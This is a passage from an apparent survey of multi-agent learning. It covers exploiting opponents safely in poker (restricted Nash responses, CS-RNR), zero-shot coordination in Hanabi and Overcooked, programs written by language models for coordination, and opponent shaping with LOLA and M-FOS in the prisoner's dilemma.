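| A80 | 41 | 1,048 | −148 | 293 | 46 |
| S1239 | 70 | 106 | 3 | 111 | 59 |
| S1399 | 68 | 118 | −11 | 112 | 58 |
| S2298 | 17 | 33 | 2 | 31 | 54 |

The best responses won large amounts from their targets but did badly against almost everyone else. A60 is a terrible player, since its own best response won almost three times the 750 it would have lost by always folding. Yet the best responses to the other six programs all lost to A60. The restricted responses kept much of the profit from most targets and still won on average. (The restricted response to S1239 even did slightly better than the best response, which is possible because both were computed from a simplified model.)

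S1239 and S1399 come from the same method and differ only in how long it ran, but the best response to S1399 won only 75 from S1239, about 30% less than the best response to S1239 itself. The corresponding figures for the restricted responses were 111 and 105. Small errors in a model can therefore substantially reduce a best response's winnings, even if they do not turn a profit into a loss.

A program may not know which opponent it is facing. Johanson and colleagues also built two players that each chose among four prepared counter-strategies according to their results so far. One used best responses and the other restricted responses. In 1,000-hand matches against two unfamiliar programs, the player with restricted responses won more than the near-equilibrium strategy did, while the player with best responses performed poorly.

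### When there is little data

Five million hands is far more than a program could expect to see from a real opponent. Johanson and Bowling found that with fewer than 100,000 hands, raising p made the restricted Nash response more exploitable and also less profitable against the real opponent, where it sometimes did worse than an equilibrium strategy.

The trouble comes from situations the program has rarely or never seen. The model still has to predict an action there, and in these experiments it predicted that the opponent would always call. The restricted Nash response gives that guess the same weight as a prediction based on thousands of hands, because p is the same everywhere. Data from the opponent playing a copy of itself were useless for the same reason, since such games never reach many of the situations that a different player would create.

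Johanson and Bowling's data biased response instead sets a separate probability for each information state I, depending on how often the program has seen the opponent act there. One version uses

p(I) = p_max × min(n(I)/10, 1)

where n(I) is the number of observations and p_max is the most that the program will trust the model. With p_max = 0.9, the opponent in the modified game has to follow the model 90% of the time after ten observations, 36% after four and never after none. Where the program knows nothing, it prepares for a perfect opponent.

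They tested this on an overly aggressive player that no strategy using the same simplified game could beat by more than 28 thousandths of a bet. The data biased response worked with any amount of data, though it gained very little after only 100 or 1,000 hands. With that little data, it also became only slightly more exploitable, unless p_max was 1. It could also learn from games the opponent played against itself, but less well. Every observation included both players' cards, whereas a real opponent's cards usually stay hidden after a fold.

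Requiring some evidence was not enough on its own, because a version that gave the model full weight after a single observation still overfitted to it and did worse against the real opponent as p_max rose.

### Risking only what the opponent has given away

All these methods accept some risk from the start. Sam Ganzfried and Tuomas Sandholm's 2015 work on safe exploitation sets a stricter standard, requiring the program's expected payoff over the whole match to be at least the value of the game. *Adapting Beyond the Depth Limit* (Milec, Kovařík and Lisý, 2025) summarises the rule as tracking the profit from the opponent's mistakes and risking at most that amount.

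In the ace-and-queen poker game from the previous section, betting an ace at equilibrium earns about 1.67 chips on average and checking it earns 1, so a bettor who checks an ace gives the caller 2/3 of a chip. The caller may then suspect that this player's bets are mostly bluffs and want to call all of them. At worst, the bettor bets only aces and earns 0.50 chips a hand instead of the equilibrium 0.33. Calling every bet therefore risks 1/6 of a chip a hand, and the gain from one checked ace offsets that risk for four hands.

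The program has to count what each of the opponent's mistakes is worth on average, not the chips it won. Otherwise, after a lucky run of cards, it could risk more than those mistakes were worth.

The rule never permits exploitation in rock-paper-scissors. The uniform strategy only breaks even on average, even against someone who always throws rock, so the program never has any profit to risk. To beat such a player, the program has to accept a possible loss.

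The rule is also hard to apply in large games. *Safe Opponent Exploitation* (Jeary and Turrini, 2023) points out that it has worked in small games where the exact equilibrium is usually known. In no-limit hold'em, even a program's safest strategy is approximate and might lose something to a perfect opponent. *Safe and Robust Subgame Exploitation in Imperfect Information Games* (2024) proposes a looser standard, "adaptation safety", under which adapting to an opponent should not make a program more exploitable than it already was.

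### Searching with a model of the opponent

Computing a restricted Nash response for the whole game is impractical in no-limit hold'em. Milec and colleagues' 2021 method computes one during play by searching a few moves ahead, as DeepStack does. It uses the opponent model within the search and assumes that both sides play perfectly after that.

The fully exploitative version (p = 1) won 1.774 big blinds per hand against the no-limit poker program Slumbot, compared with 1.388 for an earlier method designed for poker. Milec and colleagues used Slumbot's own strategy as the model, so the result measures how well the search exploits a correct model, not how well it would do against an opponent whose strategy is unknown.

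A method that assumes perfect play beyond its search depth misses mistakes the opponent makes later. Milec and colleagues illustrate this in their 2025 paper with a tiny version of Battleships, in which each player hides one ship on a 2 × 2 grid. The opponent always shoots at the top-left corner last, so placing the ship there always wins. The 2021 method scored only 0.25, the value of the game, when it searched one or two of the opponent's moves ahead, but it found the winning placement when it searched three ahead.

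The newer method gives the program a few complete strategies to choose from at the end of the search. It plays out each one against the model, so the result reflects the opponent's later mistakes. In the small Battleships game, it found the winning placement at every search depth. In Leduc poker, it won 2.3 a game from an opponent that only checked or folded in the first round and only bet or called in the second, while the 2021 method won 1.0. Against 1,000 randomly generated opponents, however, the newer method averaged 2.54 and the 2021 method 2.48, so the advantage is large only when the important mistakes come late.

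The small set of strategies also limits the method. Milec and colleagues used only two in Leduc poker, one very cautious and one very aggressive, and the method could not find an unexploitable strategy with them. It also needs a finished opponent model but does not include a way to build one.

### Networks trained on weak players

A neural network can learn to recognise and respond to an opponent's weaknesses without a separate model and solver. In *AlphaExploitem*, Murgoci, Spaan and Oren (2026) trained a poker agent against a league of its past versions, other saved copies of itself and hand-written weak players, such as one that nearly always raises and one that always calls. One transformer network summarises each earlier hand against the current opponent, and another combines the summaries. The agent chooses an action based on the combined summary, its cards and the current betting.

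In Leduc poker, the agent won 1.10 big blinds a hand from the weak players it had trained against and 1.16 from new ones. When Murgoci and colleagues hid the earlier hands from it, these figures fell to 0.54 and 0.52. A similar agent trained only by league play, without any history, won about 0.5 from the weak players, so the unfamiliar blank input probably doesn't explain the whole drop. About half of the winnings seem to come from adapting to the opponent.

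Caen, Winands and Soemers (2026), in *StratFormer*, trained a transformer in two phases. In the first phase, the agent played an equilibrium strategy while learning to predict its opponents' actions. In the second, it learned to imitate a mixture of the equilibrium strategy and the best response to each opponent. The weight on the equilibrium strategy was

λ = 0.35 × max(0, 1 − ε/0.40)

where ε is the opponent's exploitability in big blinds a hand. The agent therefore learned a pure best response to very weak opponents and stayed closer to equilibrium against stronger ones.

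StratFormer won an average of 0.106 big blinds per hand more than an equilibrium strategy against 12 new Leduc opponents. Most of this came from one extremely aggressive player, against whom it gained 0.821. Without that player, the average gain was about 0.04. StratFormer did 0.171 worse than the equilibrium strategy against a player who called slightly too often. Caen and colleagues suggest that it bluffed too much against someone who rarely folds, so predicting an opponent's actions was not enough to produce the right counter-strategy.

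Both papers test safety by playing the agent against an equilibrium strategy. AlphaExploitem came close to breaking even, and StratFormer did 0.050 worse than an equilibrium player would have done. These results do not show that either agent is hard to exploit. In rock-paper-scissors, for example, always playing paper breaks even against the uniform equilibrium strategy but has an exploitability of 1. Timbers and colleagues' Leduc agent showed the same gap between match results and exploitability.

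### Checking a strategy before playing it

Li and Huang addressed this gap in July 2026 with a method called confidence-scheduled restricted responses (CS-RNR). It measures the exploitability of every new strategy before using it. The program starts with an equilibrium strategy and reconsiders at set points during a match, such as after 40, 80 and 160 hands:

1. **Detect.** It groups similar situations and counts the opponent's actions in each group. It treats a difference from equilibrium play as real only if the whole confidence interval for an action's frequency lies more than 10 percentage points from the equilibrium frequency.
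2. **Model.** It builds an opponent model using the end of each interval nearest to equilibrium, so it assumes the smallest mistake consistent with the data.
3. **Respond.** It computes restricted responses to the model for several values of p, applying p separately at each information state as in the data biased response.
4. **Check.** It computes exactly how much a perfect adversary could win from each response. It plays a response only if this amount is within a fixed budget.

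The check does not use the opponent model. If the model is wrong, the program may win less than expected, but its average loss on any hand still stays within the budget.

Li and Huang first measured what restricted responses can achieve in Leduc with a perfect model of the opponent. Against one player who called far too often, the response at p = 0.5 earned 46% of the best response's gain with 6% of its exploitability. The trade-off was worse against other opponents. Against the mildest one, low-risk responses could earn hardly any profit, so no single value of p works well against every opponent.

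They then played 800-hand matches against 24 weak opponents without giving the program a model in advance. The budget was 0.15 chips a hand. One of the other methods, a yes-or-no gate, plays an equilibrium strategy, tests a possible exploit in a tenth of the hands, and switches to a full best response only if the winnings confirm that the exploit works. The table gives each method's average gain over equilibrium play in the last fifth of the match.

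| Method | Gain, chips a hand | Opponents exploited | Highest exploitability played |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best response with perfect knowledge | 1.169 | 24 | 6.11 |
| Yes-or-no gate | 0.034 | 11 | Not checked |
| Coin toss between best response and equilibrium | 0.227 | 13 | 2.04 |
| Restricted response, p always 0.5 | 0.193 | 13 | 0.143 |
| CS-RNR | 0.209 | 13 | 0.150 |

CS-RNR gained 6.2 times as much as the gate, but only 18% of what was possible with perfect knowledge. It barely improved on the restricted response with a fixed p of 0.5, which also happened to stay within the exploitability budget. The check guarantees staying within the budget, whereas a fixed p of 0.7 led to an exploitability of 0.248 in a smaller comparison, well over the budget. The coin toss gained slightly more than CS-RNR but was almost 14 times as exploitable, for the same reason as in rock-paper-scissors.

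Detecting mistakes takes a long time when they are small and spread over many situations. Li and Huang estimate that detecting a change in frequency from 10% to 28% takes about 1,000 observations, but an 800-hand match provides only tens to about a hundred in each group. With a detector better suited to long matches, CS-RNR began to exploit one of 12 such opponents in 800 hands, five in 2,400 and seven in 5,000. It can also miss large mistakes in rare situations. In a larger version of Leduc with five card ranks, a best response would have won at least 1.3 chips a hand from three of the opponents, but CS-RNR gained nothing because it had too few observations of the relevant situation.

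In Leduc, the check takes about 3 milliseconds, compared with 6.6 seconds to compute the response. But it requires a search of the whole game tree, so Li and Huang could use it only in games small enough to solve. The lower bounds available for no-limit hold'em cannot show that a strategy is within its budget.

### Opponents who feign weakness

An opponent can fake a weakness to trap a program that tries to exploit it. Ganzfried and Sun describe a poker player who starts out very cautiously, waits for others to take advantage and then becomes aggressive. The program's observations before the switch are accurate, but more of them only make it more confident in the wrong model.

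In rock-paper-scissors, an opponent who pretends to be the rock-heavy player loses 0.25 a round to a program that always plays paper, then wins 1 a round after switching to scissors. The opponent comes out ahead if the program takes more than a quarter as many rounds to detect the switch as the pretence lasted. If the program instead plays the restricted response of rock 1/3 and paper 2/3, the opponent loses 1/6 a round during the pretence and wins 1/3 a round after the switch, so the program loses overall only if detection takes more than half as many rounds as the pretence.

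Li and Huang tested CS-RNR in Leduc against an opponent of this kind, which played badly at first, then switched to the perfect counter-strategy once CS-RNR had begun to exploit it. Over the whole match, CS-RNR lost an average of 0.009 chips a hand. The same program without a budget lost an average of 1.25 chips a hand, and more than 3 on its worst hands.

The budget limits the damage from a trap but does not prevent it. Li and Huang's guarantee applies to each hand separately, so an opponent who always knew the program's current strategy could in principle win up to 0.15 chips on every hand, or 120 chips in an 800-hand match. Ganzfried and Sandholm's rule would prevent an expected loss over the match, because the program could risk only what the opponent had already lost through mistakes, and a player feigning weakness could expect to win back no more than that.

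## Cooperating with unfamiliar partners

A program that prepares for a perfect opponent in a zero-sum game loses nothing if the opponent plays badly, but a program that prepares for a perfect partner in a cooperative game can score poorly if the partner makes mistakes. *On the Utility of Learning about Humans for Human-AI Coordination* (Carroll, Shah and colleagues, 2019) illustrates this with two small games. In the zero-sum game, the program chooses a move that guarantees 3 points and gets 7 when the human makes a mistake. In the cooperative game, it chooses a move that would earn 8 with a good partner, but gets 1 when the human makes a mistake.

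Self-play adds another problem because copies of a program can settle on any convention that works between them, even one that no stranger would share. Jha, Carvalho and colleagues (2025), in *Cross-environment Cooperation Enables Zero-shot Multi-agent Coordination*, point out that copies in a zero-sum game keep looking for ways to beat each other, so they keep meeting new strategies. In a cooperative game, once two copies find a convention that works, neither gains by trying another.

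Zero-shot coordination means cooperating well with a partner the agent never met in training, without time to adapt. Researchers usually test it by pairing agents from separate training runs of the same method, as in the laser tag experiment. The average result of these pairings is the cross-play score, while the self-play score comes from pairing agents that trained together. A large gap between the two suggests that the agents rely on private conventions.

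### The lever game and other-play

Hu, Lerer and colleagues (2020), in *"Other-Play" for Zero-Shot Coordination*, describe a game in which two strangers each choose one of ten levers without communicating. They score only if they choose the same lever, earning 0.9 points for one particular lever and 1 point for any of the other nine.

Two copies that train together settle on one of the nine levers and earn 1 every time, but another pair will probably settle on a different one. Strangers who each pick among the nine at random match one time in nine, for an average of 0.11. The odd lever is the only one they can tell apart from the rest, so they can both choose it and earn 0.9 every time. Agents trained by ordinary self-play never choose it, because another lever always scores higher in training.

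Other-play changes the training so that the odd lever wins. It uses the game's symmetries, which are ways of relabelling situations and actions that leave the rules and payoffs unchanged. Swapping two of the nine equal levers is a symmetry, but swapping one of them with the odd lever is not. If J is the team's average score and π₁ and π₂ are the players' strategies, other-play maximises

E_φ[J(π₁, φ(π₂))]

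where φ is a random symmetry. "Always choose lever 3" now earns only 1/9, because relabelling sends the partner to a random one of the nine. The odd lever still earns 0.9. In practice, each agent sees and acts on its own random relabelling of every training game, and the rest of the training works as in self-play.

### Hanabi

Hanabi is a cooperative card game in which players see their partners' cards but not their own. The deck has cards numbered 1 to 5 in five colours, and the team must play each colour in order. Each correctly played card scores a point, up to 25. On each turn, a player plays a card, discards one, or spends one of eight shared hint tokens to point out all of a partner's cards of one colour or number. The game ends after three wrong plays, and most studies then count the score as zero.

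Players can agree that a hint means more than its literal content. Hu and colleagues examined one self-play agent that used a hint about a particular colour to mean "discard your first card". An agent from another run took the same hint to mean "play your second card". High self-play scores, including the records that Sokota and colleagues set with Ataraxos, therefore do not measure how well a program plays with unfamiliar partners.

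The colours in Hanabi are interchangeable, so other-play shuffles them separately for each agent so that agents cannot give a colour a secret meaning. Hu and colleagues trained 12 agents with each method. Ordinary self-play agents averaged 23.97 with their training partners and 2.52 in cross-play. Other-play raised the cross-play score to 15.32. Adding a training task, predicting which cards are safe to play or discard, raised the cross-play score to 17.65 without other-play and 22.07 with it. Self-play scores stayed at about 24 in all four cases.

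Hu and colleagues also asked 20 members of a board game club to play one game with an other-play agent and one with a self-play agent. The players averaged 15.75 points with the other-play agent and 9.15 with the self-play agent, counting points scored before a third wrong play. They made three wrong plays in 45% of games with the other-play agent and 85% with the self-play agent. This self-play agent had scored 20.99 in cross-play with agents that differed from it only in random seed, so a good cross-play score does not guarantee good play with people.

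Other-play needs someone to specify the symmetries, and it does not prevent every private convention. One of its agents used a hint about any colour to mean "play your fifth card", which works however the colours are shuffled. In *A New Formalism, Method and Open Issues for Zero-Shot Coordination*, Treutlein, Dennis and colleagues (2021) found that several incompatible strategies can tie for the best other-play score, and independent runs may produce different ones. Adding a tie-breaking rule solves the formal problem, but Treutlein and colleagues argue that zero-shot coordination was supposed to avoid arbitrary tie-breaking.

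### Off-belief learning

Hu, Lerer and colleagues (2021), in *Off-Belief Learning*, took a different approach, which controls how an agent interprets its partner's actions. The method starts from a fixed strategy π₀, usually random play, and trains a new strategy π₁ under two assumptions:

- All past actions came from π₀.
- All future actions will come from π₁.

A random player's choice of hint reveals nothing about its intentions. The agent therefore learns only the literal fact from a hint, such as which of its cards are green. But it expects its partner to use such facts sensibly later, so it still has a reason to give useful hints.

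A small game shows the effect. Alice sees whether a pet is a cat or a dog, and Bob has to guess which it is. A correct guess earns the team 10 and a wrong one costs 10, but Bob can decline to guess and take 0.5. Alice has three options:

- **Turn on a light.** Bob treats this as a random act, so a guess would average 0. He declines, and the team gets 0.5.
- **End the game.** The team gets 1.
- **Remove a barrier so that Bob can see the pet.** This costs 5, but Bob then guesses correctly, so the team gets 5.

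In a game where Alice sees a pet and Bob must guess what it is, an Alice trained with off-belief learning removes the barrier that hides the pet from Bob, and the pair earns 5 in both self-play and cross-play. Agents trained by self-play instead use a light that Alice can turn on as a free signal, and they earn 10 with their training partners. Agents from different runs disagree about what the light means in about half of pairings, and then they lose 10. A level-1 Alice, who best-responds to a random partner, ends the game for 1, because a random Bob would ignore the pet even if he saw it.

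Hu and colleagues proved that a given π₀ always leads to the same π₁, so independent runs should produce the same strategy. Level 2 repeats the process with the level-1 strategy as its new π₀, so a level-2 agent interprets a hint as coming from a partner who shares useful facts. Each further level builds on the one before, which brings back conventions that every run can reproduce.

In Hanabi, a belief network predicts the agent's hidden cards as if the partner had been playing π₀, and training simulates the next turns from that prediction. The table gives average two-player scores, including those from games with an agent that imitates human players.

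| Method | Self-play | Cross-play | With human imitation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary self-play | 23.97 | 2.52 | 0.83 |
| Other-play | 24.14 | 21.77 | 8.55 |
| Level-k reasoning | 16.97 | 17.17 | 13.03 |
| Off-belief, level 1 | 20.92 | 20.85 | 13.56 |
| Off-belief, level 2 | 23.41 | 23.24 | 16.03 |
| Off-belief, level 4 | 24.10 | 23.76 | 16.76 |

The level 1 agent scores almost 21 without any conventions. Most of the later improvement comes at level 2, when the agent starts to assume its partner had a reason for each hint.

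### Overcooked and a model of human play

Coordination can also fail when no information is hidden. Carroll and colleagues built a simplified version of the video game Overcooked with five small kitchens. Two cooks put three onions in a pot, wait for the soup, put it on a plate and serve it. They share the reward and try to serve as many soups as possible. In one kitchen, the cooks walk around a central counter and block each other if they go in opposite directions.

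Carroll and colleagues recorded about 16 games between pairs of people in each kitchen and trained a network to imitate them. They then trained an agent with this network as its partner, which amounts to learning a best response to a model of human play. Sixty people each played in all five kitchens with one type of agent. In three kitchens, the agent trained with the human model scored higher than agents trained by self-play or in a population. In the other two, it scored about the same as the better of those agents.

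The self-play agents adapted poorly to human partners. In the ring-shaped kitchen, they usually expected traffic to move in one direction and kept bumping into people until the people gave way. In a kitchen with two pots, they used only one and waited beside it while their human partner filled the other. The agent trained with the human model used both pots, and it tended to follow the person's choice of route when carrying onions.

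The human model was crude, and it imitated people poorly in two kitchens. It might have succeeded because it behaved more erratically than a self-play partner and so exposed the agent to more situations. Carroll and colleagues thought this explanation unlikely, but they suggested that training one agent in many kitchens might recover much of what self-play loses.

### Fictitious co-play

If variety is what matters, an agent may not need human data at all. Strouse, McKee and colleagues (2021), in *Collaborating with Humans without Human Data*, proposed fictitious co-play, which works in two stages:

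1. **Create partners.** Train 32 agents separately by self-play and keep three versions of each, from the start of training, the halfway point and the end.
2. **Train the cooperator.** Train a new agent with partners drawn at random from this collection. The partners no longer learn, so the new agent has to adapt to them.

The separate runs provide partners with different conventions, and the early versions provide unskilled partners. Leaving out the early versions, so that the agent trained only with fully trained partners, reduced its deliveries per game from 10.6 to 4.7 when it played with an imitation of human play, and from 8.6 to 1.0 when it played with untrained partners. Increasing the number of training runs from 4 to 32 raised deliveries with the human imitation from 8.4 to 10.6, but 128 runs raised them only to 10.8.

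Strouse and colleagues then had 114 people play 20 one-minute games each with a variety of agents. Teams with the fictitious co-play agent delivered the most soups. People also preferred it to every other agent, though the preference over the agent trained with a human model was only just statistically significant (p = 0.047). People did about equally well with the agent trained with a human model and with one trained in a population of learning agents, but clearly preferred the first.

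The method needs no human data for training, although Strouse and colleagues used the human-imitating agent as one of the test partners when choosing which agents to try with people. *Shaping Zero-Shot Coordination via State Blocking* (2026) adds support for training with imperfect partners. It reports a study of 40 people in which its agent, trained with varied and suboptimal partners, had fewer collisions per delivery.

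Agents trained with a varied collection of partners can still fail to adapt to some new ones. *PopGen* (2026) tested agents in Overcooked with partners that do only part of the work. When the partner plated and served soup but never fetched onions, fictitious co-play agents did not start fetching them. The paper's own agent put about five onions in the pot per game, while a self-play agent put in none.

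### Ad hoc teamwork

In ad hoc teamwork, an agent joins unfamiliar teammates and usually learns about them during play. The teammates may be humans or agents trained by any method, whereas the strict form of zero-shot coordination assumes that both sides prepared to meet strangers. Albrecht and Stone describe one approach in which the agent classifies another agent's behaviour and then uses a strategy prepared for that class.

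In the ring-shaped kitchen, for example, an agent could prepare for partners who move clockwise or anticlockwise. It could use type inference, as in the rock-paper-scissors example, to identify its partner's type after a few steps, and then follow the same route. A wrong guess does little harm here, but acting on a misread hint in Hanabi can use up one of the team's three permitted mistakes.

A partner may be adapting at the same time. If each cook changes direction to make way for the other, they block each other again. Carroll and colleagues noticed that people learned to work around the self-play agents' habits. Their own agent could not learn to take advantage of such adaptation, because the human model it trained with never adapted.

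*Partially Observable Zero-shot coordination by Predicting Intention of Partner* (2026) sets a harder inference problem in a ring-shaped kitchen with onions, tomatoes and three possible recipes. The cooks cannot see each other from opposite sides of the ring. The agent has to work out the recipe from the contents of the pot and from which ingredient its partner goes to fetch. The five original kitchens have only one recipe, so they test only whether an agent can predict where its partner will go.

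### Many kitchens or many partners?

Jha and colleagues tested training in many kitchens. Their method, cross-environment cooperation, uses ordinary self-play but generates a new kitchen for each game, so an agent cannot rely on a memorised route and has to learn more general habits, such as keeping out of its partner's way.

Eighty people played with the agents in two of the standard kitchens. The cross-environment agent had never seen either kitchen, but it scored higher with people than a fictitious co-play agent that had trained there. It scored lower than E3T, which had also trained there. E3T makes the self-play partner partly random and trains the agent to predict that partner's actions. People still rated the cross-environment agent higher than E3T, and it had the fewest collisions. Jha and colleagues suggest that the agent may lose points by making way for people and by adapting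 to them even when they play badly.

In 100 new kitchens, both fictitious co-play and E3T scored zero with unfamiliar partners. These results raised the possibility that varied environments could replace varied partners.

Zhang, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *Unifying Partner and Environment Diversity to Improve Human-AI Coordination*, found that training in varied environments does not fully replace training with varied partners. In a simple game, two agents had to meet at one of two goals. With new partners and new goal locations, an agent trained only in varied environments scored about half as much as one trained with both kinds of variety. Agents trained separately in varied environments still formed their own conventions. In one Overcooked situation, for example, some usually moved left while others went up to the pot.

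Their combined method first trains a collection of partners by self-play across many kitchens and keeps early, middle and late versions. It then trains a new agent with random partners in random kitchens. The agent must also predict the next state of the game, which depends partly on what its partner does. Removing this prediction task clearly reduced cross-play scores. The task may explain why the combination worked here, since Jha and colleagues had combined the two kinds of variety using standard networks without good results.

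Zhang and colleagues had 73 people play with six types of agent in two standard kitchens. The combined method scored highest, although it had not trained in those kitchens and four of the others had. People also rated it the most adaptable, the least frustrating and the least likely to get in their way. The evidence favours using both kinds of variety, but the human tests used only two small kitchens and short games.

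### Hanabi with human-like partners

Varied partners have been less effective in Hanabi. Dizdarević, Hammond and colleagues (2025), in *Ad-Hoc Human-AI Coordination Challenge*, built stand-ins for human players from more than 147,000 online games. They trained networks to imitate the players, then improved them through self-play with a penalty for departing from human play. Other researchers can use 3,079 of the games for training and test an agent in 1,000 games with the stand-ins.

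The table shows average scores in the two-player game. A "best response to imitation" is trained with an imitation of human play, using Carroll and colleagues' method.

| Method | Human games used | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Stand-ins with copies of themselves | Full set | 22.76 |
| Best response to imitation | Full set | 22.59 |
| Off-belief learning, level 4 | None | 21.04 |
| Best response to imitation | Small public set | 19.41 |
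| Fictitious co-play | None | 14.01 |
| Other-play | None | 13.91 |
| Self-play | None | 10.16 |
| Imitation alone | Small public set | 2.12 |

Fictitious co-play did poorly even though it trained with 144 partners, probably because those partners covered too few of Hanabi's possible conventions. A model of human play worked very well with enough data, but with the small public dataset it did worse than off-belief learning, which used no human data. Dizdarević and colleagues have not yet tested how closely results with the stand-ins match results with people.

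DeepSeek-R1, a language model, also played 100 games. It scored 5.43 when given only a description of the game, and 9.91 when also given the conventions that the human players follow.

### Strategies written by language models

Newer language models do much better when they write a strategy as a computer program. In *Coding Agents Are Zero-Shot Coordinators*, Chirra, Nakahashi and colleagues (2026) asked models to write programs that would work with independently written partners. The models could test each program only with copies of itself before revising it. Each model wrote its programs for cross-play in six separate runs.

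On Overcooked V2, a harder version of the game, these programs had the best cross-play scores in all six kitchens. The table gives results for one kitchen where the cooks have to establish a convention during the game.

| Method | Self-play | Cross-play |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary self-play | 194 | −30 |
| Other-play | 175 | −11 |
| Fictitious co-play | 95 | 23 |
| Programs by GPT-6 Astra | 214 | 177 |
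| Programs by Claude Fable 5.1 | 231 | 218 |

Chirra and colleagues found that programs worked together even when different models wrote them. This may be a harder test than pairing programs from separate runs of one model, which may be similar. The approach also worked in newly designed kitchens. GPT-6 Astra could not correctly name any of the six original kitchens, so it probably was not recalling solutions to them. These Overcooked tests did not include human partners.

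For Hanabi, Chirra and colleagues relaxed the assumption that partners have agreed on nothing beforehand, since human players often learn a shared set of conventions. They gave the models a written description of the simplest set. The programs the models wrote outscored earlier zero-shot methods when paired with Will-Hanabi, a program from the Hanabi community that follows those conventions, but were weaker than the best earlier methods in self-play and cross-play. Chirra and colleagues then used these programs to guide reinforcement learning, rewarding an agent for staying close to the programs' choices. This hybrid roughly matched the strongest methods in self-play and cross-play, and scored highest with both Will-Hanabi and Dizdarević and colleagues' human stand-ins.

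## Games of mixed motives: influencing learners and negotiating

Partners in Hanabi or Overcooked share one score. In many other games, each player has a separate payoff, and their interests only partly align. The prisoner's dilemma is the standard small example. Two players each choose to cooperate or defect, and the table lists each pair of payoffs, with the row player's first.

| | Other cooperates | Other defects |
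|---|---|---|
| Cooperate | −1, −1 | −3, 0 |
| Defect | 0, −3 | −2, −2 |

Cooperating always lowers a player's own payoff by 1 and raises the other player's by 2. In a single round, defecting is therefore the best response to either move, and two players who reason this way get −2 each, when both would have got −1 by cooperating.

Players who meet repeatedly can react to each other's earlier moves. Tit-for-tat, for example, cooperates first and then copies the other player's last move. Two tit-for-tat players earn −1 a round, and neither gains by deviating if they expect the game to last long enough, but it is also an equilibrium for both players to always defect.

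Independent learners tend to learn to defect. In *Learning with Opponent-Learning Awareness*, Foerster, Chen and colleagues (2017) trained pairs of agents whose strategies consisted of five probabilities of cooperating, one for the first round and one for each possible result of the previous round. Agents that followed the gradient of their own payoff, treating the other agent as fixed, averaged −1.98 a round. A random starting strategy hardly reciprocates, so cooperating lowers an agent's payoff by 1 and brings little in return. Both agents therefore cooperate less, and once both always defect, neither gains by cooperating alone.

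### Looking one update ahead

Foerster and colleagues' method, LOLA, takes the other agent's learning into account. Let θ₁ and θ₂ be the two agents' strategy parameters and V₁ and V₂ their expected payoffs. An ordinary learner changes θ₁ to increase V₁(θ₁, θ₂). A LOLA agent instead tries to increase what it will earn after the other agent's next update:

V₁(θ₁, θ₂ + η∇θ₂V₂(θ₁, θ₂))

Here η is the other agent's learning rate. The other agent's update depends on θ₁, so the LOLA agent can influence it. Differentiating an approximation of this objective gives the change in θ₁:

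δ∇θ₁V₁ + δη(∇θ₂V₁)ᵀ∇θ₁∇θ₂V₂

The part before the plus sign is the ordinary update, with learning rate δ. In the extra term, ∇θ₂V₁ measures how changes in the other agent's strategy affect the LOLA agent's payoff. The second derivative measures how the LOLA agent's strategy affects the direction in which the other agent learns. Together, these derivatives push the LOLA agent towards strategies that teach the other agent to behave in ways that benefit the LOLA agent.

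A simplified prisoner's dilemma shows the effect. Suppose the other player cooperates with probability q. The agent answers cooperation with cooperation with probability r, and always answers defection with defection. Over a long game, the payoffs per round are

V₁ = −2 − rq + 2q and V₂ = −2 − q + 2rq

An ordinary learner lowers r because its payoff falls at a rate of q as r rises. But the other player's payoff changes with q at a rate of 2r − 1, so that player learns to cooperate more whenever r is above 1/2. LOLA adds 2η(2 − r) to the gradient for r. If r and q are both 0.5 and η is 0.3, the ordinary gradient is −0.5 and the added term is +0.9, so the agent learns to reciprocate more. If η is 0.1, the added term is +0.3 and the agent still learns to reciprocate less.

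In Foerster and colleagues' experiments, pairs of LOLA agents averaged −1.06 a round and mostly learned tit-for-tat. When a LOLA agent played an ordinary learner, it scored −1.28 and the learner scored −1.54. Both scored higher than ordinary learners playing each other, so an agent facing an ordinary learner gains by switching to LOLA.

LOLA agents also played the Coin Game, in which a red and a blue agent collect coins on a small grid. An agent earns 1 point for any coin it takes, but if the coin is the other agent's colour, that agent loses 2. Ordinary learners took every coin they could, which earns zero points on average. In pairs of LOLA agents that could read each other's network parameters, about 80% of the coins each agent took were its own colour. The figure fell to about 60% when the agents had to estimate those parameters from observed moves.

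### When two LOLA agents meet

An unfamiliar opponent would not normally reveal its parameters, payoffs or learning rule. LOLA also assumes that the other agent is an ordinary learner, which is false when two LOLA agents play each other.

Letcher, Foerster and colleagues (2018), in *Stable Opponent Shaping in Differentiable Games*, illustrate the problem with a tandem bicycle whose riders face opposite directions. Each rider finds it easier to pedal forwards, but the bicycle moves smoothly only if both drive it in the same direction. Two LOLA riders each push harder, expecting the other to give way, and both end up worse off than at an equilibrium. The paper's remedy is to weaken LOLA's extra term near an equilibrium or when it conflicts too strongly with a more cautious update, and agents trained this way still learned tit-for-tat.

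The same behaviour works very badly in Chicken, where two drivers head towards each other. If only one swerves, that driver loses 1 to the other. If neither swerves, they crash and each loses 100. In *Model-Free Opponent Shaping*, Lu, Willi and colleagues (2022) found that pairs of LOLA agents averaged −85.96, because both usually went straight.

### Extortion

LOLA also looks only one update ahead. Lu and colleagues' method, M-FOS, plans over the other agent's whole course of learning by treating it as one long game. At each step of this game, M-FOS chooses a strategy for the next episode, the two agents play, and the other agent updates by its own rule. Standard reinforcement learning or evolutionary search then finds the sequence of strategies that earns the most over 100 episodes. M-FOS does not require the other agent's learning rule, although in the small games it had access to the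 other agent's current strategy.

In the prisoner's dilemma, M-FOS averaged −0.51 against an ordinary learner, which averaged −2.14. An agent can earn more than −1 only by sometimes defecting against a player who cooperates. Suppose the agent in the simplified game above answers cooperation with cooperation 60% of the time. The other player earns −1.8 by always cooperating and −2 by always defecting, so it learns to cooperate, and the agent earns −0.6. William Press and Freeman Dyson described such extortion strategies in 2012.

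M-FOS reduced the learner's payoff below what mutual defection would have given it. M-FOS played tit-for-tat until the learner cooperated reliably, then switched repeatedly between extortion and outright defection. The learner improves its strategy only a little after each episode, so it was always adjusting to a strategy M-FOS had already stopped using. M-FOS also exploited LOLA, scoring −0.73 to LOLA's −2.09.

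Two M-FOS agents, however, averaged −1.01 against each other with strategies close to tit-for-tat. Lu and colleagues had first trained them against ordinary learners, then gradually replaced those learners with other M-FOS agents. Opponent shaping can therefore sustain cooperation between agents that can influence each other, but it can also be used to extort an agent that only adapts.

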